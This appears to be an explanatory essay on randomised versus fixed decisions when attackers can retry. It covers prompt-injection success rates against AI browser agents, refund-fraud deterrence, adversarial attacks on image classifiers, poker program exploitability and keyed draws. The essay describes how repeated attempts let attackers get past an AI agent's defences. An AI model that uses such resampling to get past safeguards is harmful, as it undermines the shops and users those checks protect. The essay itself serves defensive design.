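The meaning of such figures depends on what the percentage counts. Anthropic has also published results for its browser extension, where improved safeguards cut the share of individual attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, for the reason the table suggests, but the rate per attempt alone isn't enough to calculate it.

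A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the true success rate were 2% per scenario, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic, which developed Opus 5, warns that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because real attackers invent new ones.

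### Withdrawing a flagged claim

The shop's random checks have the same weakness if a customer can withdraw a claim. In the earlier calculation, a cheat gained 100 dollars from an unchecked false claim and lost 400 from a checked one, so a 20% chance of a check removed his profit. If he can withdraw the claim without penalty as soon as the shop asks for a video, he loses only what he spent on filing it, perhaps a few minutes' work or the price of a new account.

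If filing costs c dollars and the shop checks with probability q, one filing earns him on average

100 × (1 − q) − c

At q = 0.2 this is 80 − c, so the 20% check deters him only if each filing costs at least 80 dollars. If a filing costs 1 dollar, the shop has to check 99% of claims to deter him.

He can also refile after every withdrawal until a claim goes through unchecked. This takes 1/(1 − q) filings on average, so he collects 100 dollars and spends c/(1 − q). The next table assumes that a filing costs 1 dollar.

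| Odds of a check | Average profit if he files once | Average profit if he keeps refiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.00 | 98.75 |
| 50% | 49.00 | 98.00 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 90.00 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If a shop responded to fraud by raising its odds of requesting a video from 20% to 90%, a cheat who files once would lose most of his profit. A cheat who refiles would lose less than 9 dollars of his profit, while the shop would send four and a half times as many video requests.

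### Making a flag cost something

A penalty on flagged claims restores the original odds if it applies even when the customer withdraws. A 400-dollar penalty replaces the loss in the original calculation, so checking 20% of claims again removes the cheat's profit, even if filing is free. If he refiles until he escapes a check, he files 1/(1 − q) times on average, which multiplies his average result per filing by that number. This can enlarge a profit or a loss, but it can't turn a loss into a profit. At q = 0.25, he loses 25 dollars on average by filing once and 33 dollars by persisting.

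Smaller penalties require more checks, as before, and a 25-dollar penalty would require checking 80% of claims. The penalty also has to take away something the exploiter values, so closing his account won't deter him if he can open another in a minute.

Most flagged customers are honest, so the shop shouldn't charge them all. It can penalise only those who fail the check or withdraw. But an honest customer who threw the broken lamp away can't film it. If 200 honest customers are asked for a video and 5% can't provide one, ten of them lose 400 dollars each. The shop would need to give them another way to prove their claims, one that is hard for cheats to use.

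Under a milder rule, once the shop has asked for a video, any later claim on that order goes to the same check. The cheat then gets one draw per order instead of as many as he likes, which limits his profit from each order. But the shop still needs a penalty to discourage him from trying, because the draw earns him 80 dollars on average before costs and he otherwise has nothing to lose from it.

### The Nag Factor

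Researchers who defend image classifiers had already argued about repeated attempts. An attacker can often make a classifier misidentify a picture by making changes too small for a person to notice. Many proposed defences add random noise to each picture before classifying it, in the hope of disrupting those changes.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that an attacker might submit the same picture again. They called this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier adds fresh noise each time, the attacker's chance of getting at least one wrong verdict grows by the formula above. A classifier that chooses its noise once and keeps it is just as accurate on average at the first attempt, and repetition doesn't reduce its accuracy.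 But, as with any pinned answer, if it misclassifies a picture once, it will do so every time.

The researchers tested the argument on *randomised smoothing*, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. They ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, grouped the results into votes of various sizes, and calculated how often an attacker would get at least one wrong verdict by resubmitting the same unaltered picture. Accuracy stayed level with fixed noise, but with fresh noise it kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, even when each vote used 100 copies, the number that the defence's inventors had used.

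Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fresh noise helps against an attacker who designs his changes carefully. With smoothing, fresh noise made almost no difference once each vote included about five copies. A defence using energy-based models was nearly as strong with fixed noise as with fresh noise.

The results for a third defence, DiffPure, count against them. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it, which tends to remove the attacker's changes as well. The defended classifier correctly classified 88% of attacked pictures with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, which is fair, but switching from fresh noise to a single fixed pattern nearly tripled the attacker's success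 rate, from 12% to 33%.

How soon repetition would cancel this advantage depends on how the 12% of failures are spread across the pictures. If every picture had an independent 88% chance of surviving each attempt, accuracy would fall to 77% after two attempts, 68% after three and 60% after four, below the 67% of the fixed pattern. If the same 12% of pictures failed every time, repetition would make no difference and fresh noise would remain better. The repetition test covered only smoothing, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

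Fixed noise also has a theoretical drawback. Smoothing normally comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict, but the guarantee lapses if the attacker knows the noise in advance, because he can then design his changes around it. But fixed defences are easier to examine. Lucas and colleagues used a systematic grid search on a non-random defence and found 95% of the pictures that any of their methods could show to be vulnerable. A single run of a standard attack found only 63%, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the defence much stronger than it was.

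### A proof in favour of randomising

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that a randomised classifier can beat any fixed one. They treat defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing pictures. Given any fixed classifier, they find the best attack on it and then the best classifier against that attack. Choosing between the two classifiers at random, with suitable odds, gives a lower expected loss than the original classifier, even when the attacker adapts to the mixture.

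In their illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 of the points in a diagram. Retraining the classifier on those attacks prevents 5 of them but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. A mixture with even odds leaves 2 of the original attacks working every time and 6 working half the time, and it adds 3 new ones that also work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5, slightly fewer than the 7 after retraining.

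If the attacker can repeat an attack and the classifier makes a fresh random draw each time, an attack that works half the time has a 3/4 chance of succeeding within two attempts and will almost certainly succeed within ten.

| Defence | Expected successes, one attempt | Two attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained fixed classifier | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Even mixture | 6.5 | 8.75 | 11 |

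The mixture changes from the better defence to the worse one at the second attempt. The theorem still holds, because its loss is the expected error of a single draw. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines loss in the same way.

In 2020 experiments on a standard set of small pictures, Pinot and colleagues' mixture was right 55% of the time under attack, compared with 42% for a single retrained classifier. Later research weakened this practical result more than it weakened the theorem. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that recent work had shown existing ways of building such mixtures were more vulnerable than their inventors first claimed.

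### What later work settled

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile the conflicting results in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They mention the attacker that Lucas and colleagues consider, who may try N times and needs only one success, but leave this attacker out of their analysis because they are interested in average accuracy. The two groups answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other about repetition.

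Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing classifiers helps against an attacker with a single attempt only if the attacker can fool several of them separately but not all of them with the same change. The mixture's error rate under attack equals the average error rate of its members minus a term that measures how much the attacker has to choose between fooling one and fooling another. In one of their examples, an attacker can make the best classifier with a straight dividing line err on a third of the data, while an equal mixture of two classifiers with straight dividing lines errs on a quarter.

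For any randomised rule that chooses between two possible answers, some fixed rule provably does at least as well. For example, an agent might pay a certain false claim with probability 0.4, under the exploiter's best wording, and a certain genuine claim with probability 0.7. It would then err 40% of the time on the false claim and 30% on the genuine one.

The agent can instead use a fixed threshold t, paying whenever the randomised agent would have paid with probability above t. It gets the false claim wrong if t is below 0.4 and the genuine claim wrong if t is 0.7 or more. Picking t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would therefore give error rates of 40% on the false claim and 30% on the genuine one, the same as before. Since the average error rate over all thresholds equals the old error rate, at least one threshold must do as well or better. Here every t from 0.4 up to but not including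 0.7 gets both claims right, and asking again doesn't change the answer.

A shop can estimate these probabilities by running its model many times on each claim. The pre-drawn votes of Ahmadi and colleagues do this with a threshold of 50%. If exploiters can find wordings that persuade the model 60% of the time, the shop would pay them under a majority vote but not under a threshold of 65%. With the higher threshold, however, the shop would also refuse genuine claims that the model approves less than 65% of the time.

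The theorem shows only that a good threshold exists. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two classifiers whose simple average is easier to fool than either one alone. But choosing between classifiers at random is never worse, on a single attempt, than always using the worst of them. The theorem's attacker faces no penalty for his changes, unlike the attacker in the 2020 proof, so both results can hold for two-answer decisions.

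Randomising has a firmer advantage when there are more than two answers. Suppose three equally common kinds of claim call for a refund, a replacement and a refusal. An attacker gains from any mistake and can word claims of any two kinds identically, which gives three ambiguous wordings, one for each pair. A fixed rule gives each wording a single answer, so it can protect at most one kind of claim, and the attacker can make it err at least 2/3 of the time. A rule that tosses a coin between the two possible answers errs only half the time.

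Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues use graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) and conclude that randomising can be crucial in them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomising can also help, under certain conditions, against people who adjust their behaviour to pass a test, but notes that regulations in some fields may restrict random decisions.

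These advantages again assume a single attempt. If the attacker in the three-answer example can ask twice and get a fresh toss each time, the randomised rule errs 3/4 of the time, while the fixed rule still errs 2/3 of the time.

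## What poker programs show about mixed and fixed play

Researchers have tested randomised play more thoroughly in poker than in almost any other game. A poker player who dislikes his opponent's reply can't take back his bet and try again for a different one. Poker results show how well randomising protects a player when nobody can resample his choices, and how much protection he loses when his probabilities are slightly wrong.

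### Bluffing with the right odds

Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes a game with a single bet from a textbook by Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen. In a version with invented numbers, the pot holds 100 chips. A man's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and his opponent doesn't know which. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet 300 chips. If he bets, she can fold and give him the pot, or call with 300 chips of her own.

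He should always bet a winning hand. The table shows what he earns if she knows how often he also bets a losing one.

| He bluffs with a losing hand | Her best response | His average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 50 |
| Half the time | Always fold | 75 |
| Three times in four | Either | 87.5 |
| Always | Always call | 50 |

If he never bluffs, she folds whenever he bets, so his good hands earn only the pot. If he always bluffs, she always calls. If he bluffs three times in four, she does equally well by calling or folding. She also has to mix, calling a quarter of his bets so that he gains nothing from bluffing more or less often.

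With a pot of P chips and a bet of n, the right ratio of bluffs to bets with strong hands is n/(P + n). In Kuhn poker, a three-card game that researchers use for testing, the pot is 2 chips and the bet is 1, so the ratio is 1/3. In the equilibria that *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists, the opening player also bets the worst card a third as often as the best.

Like the shop with its private costs, a poker player can also follow a fixed rule that looks random. If he could hold any of eight equally likely losing hands, he could always bluff with six of them and never with the other two. Some losing hands are better for bluffing than others. In Ganzfried's example, a player holds a low spade when three spades are on the table. His hand is worthless, but his spade makes it less likely that his opponent has a strong hand in spades and will call.

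### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Nobody can work out the odds for a full game of poker by hand. Most strong programs have used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), in which a computer plays against itself and gradually corrects its mixes. It does this in four steps:

1. Give every action at every decision an equal probability.
2. Work out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current mix. Weight the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that decision.
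3. Subtract what the current mix earned, and add the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret.
4. In the next round, play the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals, or equally if there are none. Then return to step 2.

In the one-bet game, suppose he starts by bluffing half the time and she starts by calling half the time. A bluff loses 100 chips on average, since he wins 100 or loses 300 equally often. He holds a losing hand only half the time, so the weighted result is −50. Checking earns 0 and his even mix earns −25. The regret is therefore −25 for bluffing and +25 for checking, so he never bluffs in the next round.

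| Round | He bluffs | She calls | Regret totals for bluffing and checking | Regret totals for calling and folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −25, 25 | −25, 25 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 25, 25 | −175, 25 |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 50, 0 | −225, 25 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50, −50 | −175, 25 |

From round 4 he bluffs every time. Her regret for calling rises until she starts to call in round 9, and by round 13 he has stopped bluffing. Both players' mixes keep swinging, but their averages settle. Over the first 12 rounds he bluffs 78% of the time and she calls 33% of the time, close to the correct 75% and 25%. An opponent who knew the 78% figure could call every bet and hold him to 83.3 chips, so his average strategy already has an exploitability of only about 4.

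*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes CFR as a method in which the average regret at each decision tends to zero as the rounds continue. In a two-player zero-sum game, this brings the average strategies towards equilibrium. The program has to play the average because the mix from the last round could be almost anything.

### Simplifying a game that is too large

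Two-player Texas hold'em is far larger. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player must pay a *big blind* and the other a small blind of half that size. The rules fix the size of every bet in the limit version, while the no-limit version lets players bet any number of chips they have left.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, put limit hold'em at about 10¹⁴ decision points and the no-limit game used in competitions at more than 10¹⁶⁰. Programmers made the no-limit game manageable by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. They ran CFR on this simplified game and used the resulting strategy in the real one. When an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the simplified game, the program treated it as a nearby amount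 that was.

The strategy can be very close to an equilibrium of the simplified game and still contain serious errors in the real one. Johanson et al. (2012) warn in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* that it is unlikely to be even close to the least exploitable strategy that the simplified game can express.

### How far an opponent could go

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mBB/h. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one position and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h. Any program that loses more than this would do better to fold every hand.

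In limit hold'em, a computer can find the exact best response to a program's strategy. By 2012, researchers had found that the best response would win 464 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h) against one competition program and 235 mBB/h against another. In 2015, the program Cepheus essentially solved the game, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage for its strategy. The best response to Cepheus wins just under 1 mBB/h.

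The no-limit game is too large for an exact calculation, so Lisý and Bowling wrote a simpler opponent, called *local best response*. It can look up how often the program under test would take each action with each hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely, then revises these probabilities after every action. In the one-bet game, for example, if a player always bets winning hands and bluffs with 75% of losing ones, a bet would lower the probability of a losing hand from 50% to 43%. Local best response then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

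This opponent plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Researchers can get another lower bound by freezing a program and training a second one to beat it. In either case, a low figure may only mean that the opponent played badly.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that had played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows how much local best response won, in mBB/h.

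| Program | Local best response may only fold or call | It may also bet, in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Lisý and Bowling concluded that, even allowing for chance, each program was exploitable for more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Most of the losses remained when local best response could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. Lisý and Bowling attributed the losses more to how the programs grouped hands than to how few bet sizes they considered.

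A fifth program shows how misleading a lower bound can be. It distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to the same bet sizes, it lost 536 mBB/h to the program, but an exact calculation showed that the best opponent could win 90 mBB/h using those sizes. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mBB/h.

### How exploitable programs won matches

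The same programs looked almost equally good in competition. In 2016, one-on-one matches among the top three were decided by less than 24 mBB/h. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, although it was less exploitable in Lisý and Bowling's tests.

The programs' flaws could go unpunished because few opponents were looking for them. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, found descriptions of 17 programs from the 2010 competition. Fifteen played a fixed strategy, which could include random choices but didn't adapt to opponents, and only two tried to exploit their opponents.

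An exploiter also needs to know a great deal about its opponent's strategy. Local best response looked up its opponent's probabilities for up to 1,326 possible hands. An ordinary player sees the opponent's actions, but sees their cards only when neither player folds. Players also meet only a tiny fraction of the game's situations, so they can't learn most of an opponent's strategy from play.

A refund agent has less of this protection. It may handle only a few dozen kinds of claim, so an exploiter who runs a copy of the agent can record the odds of every answer, as Lisý and Bowling did.

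### Purification and thresholding

Several poker programs did better after their makers removed some of the randomness from their play. *Purification* makes a program always choose its most likely action, or choose with equal probability among actions that tie. Most language models do this when told to follow a mix. *Thresholding* drops only the actions whose probability is below some limit and scales up the rest. With a limit of 15%, a program that would otherwise fold 10% of the time, call 30% and raise 60% would call a third of the time and raise two thirds.

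In 2010, Ganzfried and colleagues entered two no-limit programs that differed only in this last step. One used purification and the other a 15% threshold. The table gives their results in mBB/h.

| Opponent | With a 15% threshold | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, first version | −248 | −122 |
| Hyperborean, second version | −364 | −220 |
| PokerBotSLO | 108 | 159 |
| SartreNL | −42 | 13 |

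The purified program also beat the other by 80 mBB/h when they met and came first in the contest that ranked programs by total winnings. It did worse than the other against only one opponent, an extremely weak program that both beat by thousands of mBB/h.

A small game from the same paper explains how a more predictable program can do better. The entries are the program's winnings.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays middle | Opponent plays right |
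|---|---|---|---|
| Program plays up | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Program plays down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the program's simplified game leaves out the right-hand column. The program then calculates that it should play up 1/3 of the time and down 2/3. If a real opponent plays right, this mix loses 2 on average. After purification, the program always plays down and loses only 1. The 1/3 was correct only for the simplified game, so following it exactly made the loss larger. Ganzfried and colleagues compare this with overfitting, in which a statistical model follows the quirks of its data too closely.

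Purification helps in this example only because of where the error is. If the entries −4 and −1 were swapped, the mix would lose 3 and the purified strategy would lose 4. In 1.5 million random games where the program left out one row and one column, purification improved the result in 17% of cases, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. It helped more consistently in Leduc hold'em, a small game with six cards, where it improved 19 of 24 strategies against an equilibrium opponent.

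For limit hold'em, Ganzfried and colleagues could also calculate how purification and thresholding changed a program's exact exploitability, again in mBB/h.

| Treatment | Their own program, GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| 5% threshold | 326 | 244 |
| 15% threshold | 318 | 259 |
| 25% threshold | 335 | 278 |
| Purification | 350 | 437 |

GS6 became less exploitable with every treatment and was safest with a moderate threshold. Hyperborean, which was less exploitable to begin with, got worse each time. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that this is because GS6 came from a cruder simplified game, so its small probabilities were more likely to be errors, while Hyperborean's may have been useful. Too much rounding also makes a player's actions reveal too much about his cards.

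Purification does little harm in poker, probably because the hidden cards still vary a program's play. The shop's checks have no similar source of variation. If the shop checks 20% of the time, purification would remove those checks. Even a 15% threshold would remove checks made 10% of the time, which are enough to deter a cheat who stands to lose 900 dollars.

### Claudico, Libratus and DeepStack

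Human professionals were much better than rival programs at finding flaws in a program's play. In April and May 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four of the best players in the world. The humans won by about 92 mBB/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand). Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, reports that their win was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

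Much of the trouble came from bets that Claudico's simplified game didn't contain. Claudico treated each of these bets as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random with a formula that favoured the closer one. For a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, with the nearest sizes at 0 and 125, it would treat the bet as 0 with probability 1/6 and as 125 otherwise. In one hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the simplified game. Claudico treated this as no raise, which had only about a 3% chance of happening. It then played as if the pot were much smaller and folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

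Doug Polk, one of the professionals, considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. Ganzfried points out that each of these mistakes is rare but can become expensive against people who try to cause it. The opponent doesn't need to predict the random draw if he can choose a bet for which some possible draws are disastrous for the program.

The team also tried to repair Claudico during the match. The program sometimes made enormous bluffs, and it chose the hands for them badly because it ignored how its own cards changed the opponent's likely hand. The team removed the largest bets because of this flaw, but Dong Kim, another of the professionals, later told Ganzfried that those bets had been making money, according to the humans' own analysis.

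Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had built Claudico with Ganzfried, later built Libratus. It beat four professionals in January 2017, again with a strategy close to equilibrium. During the day, the humans tried unusual bet sizes to find ones it handled badly. At night, Libratus computed new replies to sizes that they had used often and that were far from any in its simplified game. A weakness they found one day could therefore be gone the next, whereas Timber Hill's trading program repeated the same mistake for months.

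DeepStack, another program from 2017, recalculates its strategy at each decision instead of relying on one large simplified game. Local best response couldn't beat it. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack is safe, since local best response also lost at first to the program it later beat by 2,403 mBB/h.

### Programs that learn to exploit

An agent that leaves its equilibrium strategy to exploit a weak opponent may become exploitable itself. Jeary and Turrini build on a method that limits this risk. The program keeps a running total of what its opponent has given away by mistake, and it exploits the opponent only when the most it could lose by doing so is no more than the current total.

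In the one-bet game, suppose the man checks with a winning hand. Averaged over the hands he might have held, this mistake costs him 37.5 chips. His opponent could then try folding to every bet, which would cost her at most 12.5 chips a hand compared with her equilibrium mix. His mistake therefore covers her possible losses for three hands. Jeary and Turrini extend the method to programs that know only an approximate equilibrium, guaranteeing only that strategy's worst-case result.

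In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network on Leduc hold'em to predict an opponent's actions and then exploit them. Against 12 opponents it hadn't met in training, it earned an average of 106 mBB/h more than an equilibrium strategy did on the same cards. It earned 821 more against an extremely aggressive opponent. But it earned 50 less against an equilibrium opponent, and 171 less against one that called slightly too often, apparently because it kept bluffing even though that opponent rarely folded.

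Murgoci and colleagues trained another network to read the full record of earlier hands. In Leduc, it won 1,160 mBB/h from opponents it hadn't seen before, but only 520 when they hid the record from it. More than half of its winnings therefore came from what it learned about the opponent during the session. It also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy.

These opponents were hand-made, and almost all of them kept to one style of play, which made them much easier to exploit than a person who changes his habits. Both groups also worked with tiny games. But a shop's refund agent can fairly be described as a static opponent in a small, repeated game, and an exploiter could train a program on its replies in much the same way.

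### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models have improved quickly at poker but still lose to specialised programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against their company's program, which plays close to equilibrium. The results below are adjusted to remove much of the effect of luck.

| Player | Average loss (mBB/h) |
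|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Before the shared cards were dealt, it also reraised almost only with its very best hands, so an opponent could guess what it held. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable", but their test can't measure how exploitable they are.

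An opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium doesn't punish a player for mixing his actions at the wrong odds. In the one-bet game, she calls a quarter of his bets, so he averages 87.5 chips whether he never bluffs, always bluffs or bluffs three times in four. He loses money only if he does something the equilibrium never does, such as checking a winning hand. The benchmark therefore counts errors like that but misses wrong odds, which would cost him 37.5 chips a hand against an opponent who noticed.

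The same caution applies to a better result for newer models. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used software to generate unfamiliar betting games, so that models couldn't have memorised the solutions. It tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In 27 games for which the researchers could compute an equilibrium, the leading models earned the value of the game against the equilibrium strategy, while weaker models earned less. This is an improvement over losing 160 mBB/h at hold'em, though the games are much smaller.

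Another of their experiments measured the value of knowing an opponent's strategy. The models played against fixed programs with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description improved the models' results by about 0.7 chips a game, roughly the best model's lead over the average of all twelve.

Training data may be part of the problem. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) argues that people's poker commentary rarely contains full mixed strategies, so a model can learn to discuss the game fluently without learning how often to choose each action. The paper's method turns a specialised program's decisions into readable rules and gives them to the model before it plays.

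### The price of another try

In poker, it is expensive to keep folding until a good hand comes. A player who waits for a pair of aces, which come once in 221 hands, pays about 165 big blinds in the meantime. In the competitions, each player started a hand with 200 big blinds. The folding player's blinds go to the other player, whereas in the coin game where the opponent could cancel a toss, the opponent paid for each toss but the agent received nothing. If the agent had received that money, at a price of 0.1 a toss, its average loss would have fallen from 1 to 0.8.

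A player also can't take back a bet after seeing the reply. Suppose the man in the one-bet game could take back his 300 chips and make his opponent decide again, as often as he liked. With a losing hand he would repeat the bet until she folded, and with a winning hand he would repeat it until she called.

| Her rule | His best average if bets are final | His best average with free retries |
|---|---|---|
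| Call a quarter of his bets at random | 87.5 | 250 |
| Always fold | 100 | 100 |

Mixing saves her 12.5 chips a hand if bets are final, but costs her 150 if he can take them back. Charging a small fee for each retry wouldn't restore the original game. When she calls his bluff, he loses 300 chips if the bet stands, so he would pay almost 300 to try again. Poker avoids this because the whole bet stays in the pot.

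The success of mixed strategies in poker is good evidence for random claim checks if the shop makes claims final on filing and penalises the ones that fail. It doesn't support letting an agent decide at random, each time a customer asks, whether to pay a refund the shop doesn't owe, because most AI agents let customers ask again without penalty.

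## Drawing an answer once under a secret key and keeping it

When customers can refile a claim, the shop needs a draw that outsiders can't predict and that gives the same result each time the claim is filed. A *keyed draw*, which the software computes from the situation and a secret key, has both properties.

Keyed draws are useful for choosing which claims to check, but they don't help an agent refuse undeserved refunds, because refusing is already a safe fixed answer.

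### Computing the draw

Suppose a customer writes that his lamp arrived broken, and the shop wants to check one claim in five. The software takes four steps:

1. It reduces the request to its situation. Here it looks up the purchase and writes down only "order 48213, item 2". It leaves out the wording, the time of filing and the reason for the claim, because the customer could change any of these to get another draw.
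2. It feeds this text and the secret key to a *pseudorandom function*. Such a function always gives the same output for the same text and key, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from independent random numbers. Most programming languages include a suitable one, called HMAC.
3. It turns the output into an action. Suppose the output, in base 16, starts with 2a7f, which is 10,879 in ordinary notation. Four such digits can take 65,536 values, and 10,879/65,536 is 0.166. This is below 0.2, so the software orders a check. For order 48214 the output might start with b3e0, which gives 0.703, and that claim would go through unchecked.
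4. It changes the key on a schedule, for example by using a new one for each month's orders.

The shop could instead make an ordinary random draw for each order and save the result. That is simpler if all its software shares one database, and it leaves no key to steal. A keyed draw needs no storage, and staff can recompute it later to see whether anyone skipped a check. But every server must use the same key. If two servers had different keys, a cheat could try both, and 96% of the time at least one would let his claim through.

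### Repeaters and people with a copy

In the earlier example, a cheat gains 100 dollars from a false claim if the shop doesn't check it and loses 400 if it does. The table shows his average profit per order when the shop checks 20% of claims and filing is free.

| What the exploiter can do | Fresh draw for each filing | Keyed draw for each order |
|---|---|---|
| File once and accept the result | 0 | 0 |
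| Withdraw a flagged claim without penalty and file again | 100 | 80 |
| Read the agent's code, model and odds, but not the key | 0 | 0 |
| Read the key too | 0 (there is no key) | 80 |

The keyed draw stops a repeater from turning a flagged order into an unflagged one by resubmitting it. The shop still needs the penalty for withdrawing. Without it, a repeater can avoid every check by withdrawing flagged orders, and so does as well as someone who has stolen the key.

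Someone who has a complete copy of the agent but not the key can learn only the odds of a check. If he runs the copy a million times under keys of his own, about 200,000 runs will call for a check, but he still won't know whether order 48213 will be checked. He therefore can't search the copy for an order that will escape a check, as he could with pinned answers, but he can still search for forged videos that fool the model.

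### What one observation gives away

Once a customer has seen whether the shop checks an order, he knows the answer for that situation until the key changes. He learns nothing useful about orders in other situations, because the outputs for different situations look independent. How much this protects the shop depends on how many orders it treats as the same situation.

Suppose the shop uses one keyed draw per customer per month to decide whether to check all of that customer's claims or none. A cheat first files a genuine claim, which costs him nothing. If the shop checks it, he files no false claims until the next month. If the shop doesn't check it, which happens 80% of the time, he files ten false claims and collects 1,000 dollars, so his profit averages 800 dollars a month. With a separate draw for each order, the same ten claims would earn him nothing on average.

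Changing the key more often shortens the time a cheat can use what he has learned, but it also gives him another draw. If the key changes at midnight, a cheat whose claim the shop flagged in the evening can withdraw it and file again in the morning, which raises his chance of escaping a check from 80% to 96%. The shop can prevent this by choosing the key by the order date, which the customer can't change, instead of the claim date. A March order then always uses the March key. If that key leaks, it exposes only the March orders, provided the shop generates each month's key separately.

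An exploiter who knows the software could also find the key without stealing it, by trying every possible key and discarding those that disagree with the results he has seen. A 20-bit key has about a million possible values, and about 28 results would usually narrow them down to one or a few. About 180 results would in principle contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, so that key is safe only because the search would take too long. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

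### Running out of coin tosses

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) study how much a player with a short secret loses to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Perfect play in n rounds of matching pennies needs n random bits, one per round. They prove that if a player has fewer than n(1 − g) bits, for any g between 0 and 1, an opponent who knows his method can win at least g per round on average.

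The opponent first lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce. In each round, he predicts the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out the sequences that don't match what the player did.

If the list is evenly split between heads and tails, he breaks even on average but learns one bit, because he can cross out half the list. If all the remaining sequences agree, he learns nothing but is certain to win 1. For any split in between, his expected winnings and the bits he expects to learn add up to more than 1.

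| Share of sequences with the commoner move | Expected winnings | Bits learned on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the player has 60 random bits, so the list starts with 2⁶⁰ sequences. Over the game, the opponent's winnings and the bits he learns must total at least 100 on average. He can't learn more than 60 bits, because after 60 only one sequence is left. He therefore wins at least 40 on average, or 0.4 a round.

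The player can hold the opponent to exactly 40 by using one bit on each of the first 60 rounds and then following a fixed pattern, since the opponent breaks even for 60 rounds and wins the other 40. Spreading the bits out doesn't help the player, and it can let the opponent win more. With two bits for three rounds, the player could choose at random among HHH, HTT, THT and TTH. The opponent breaks even on the first two rounds and then knows the third move, so he wins 1 in total. If the player chose among HHH, HHT, HTT and TTT instead, the opponent would win 1.5 on average.

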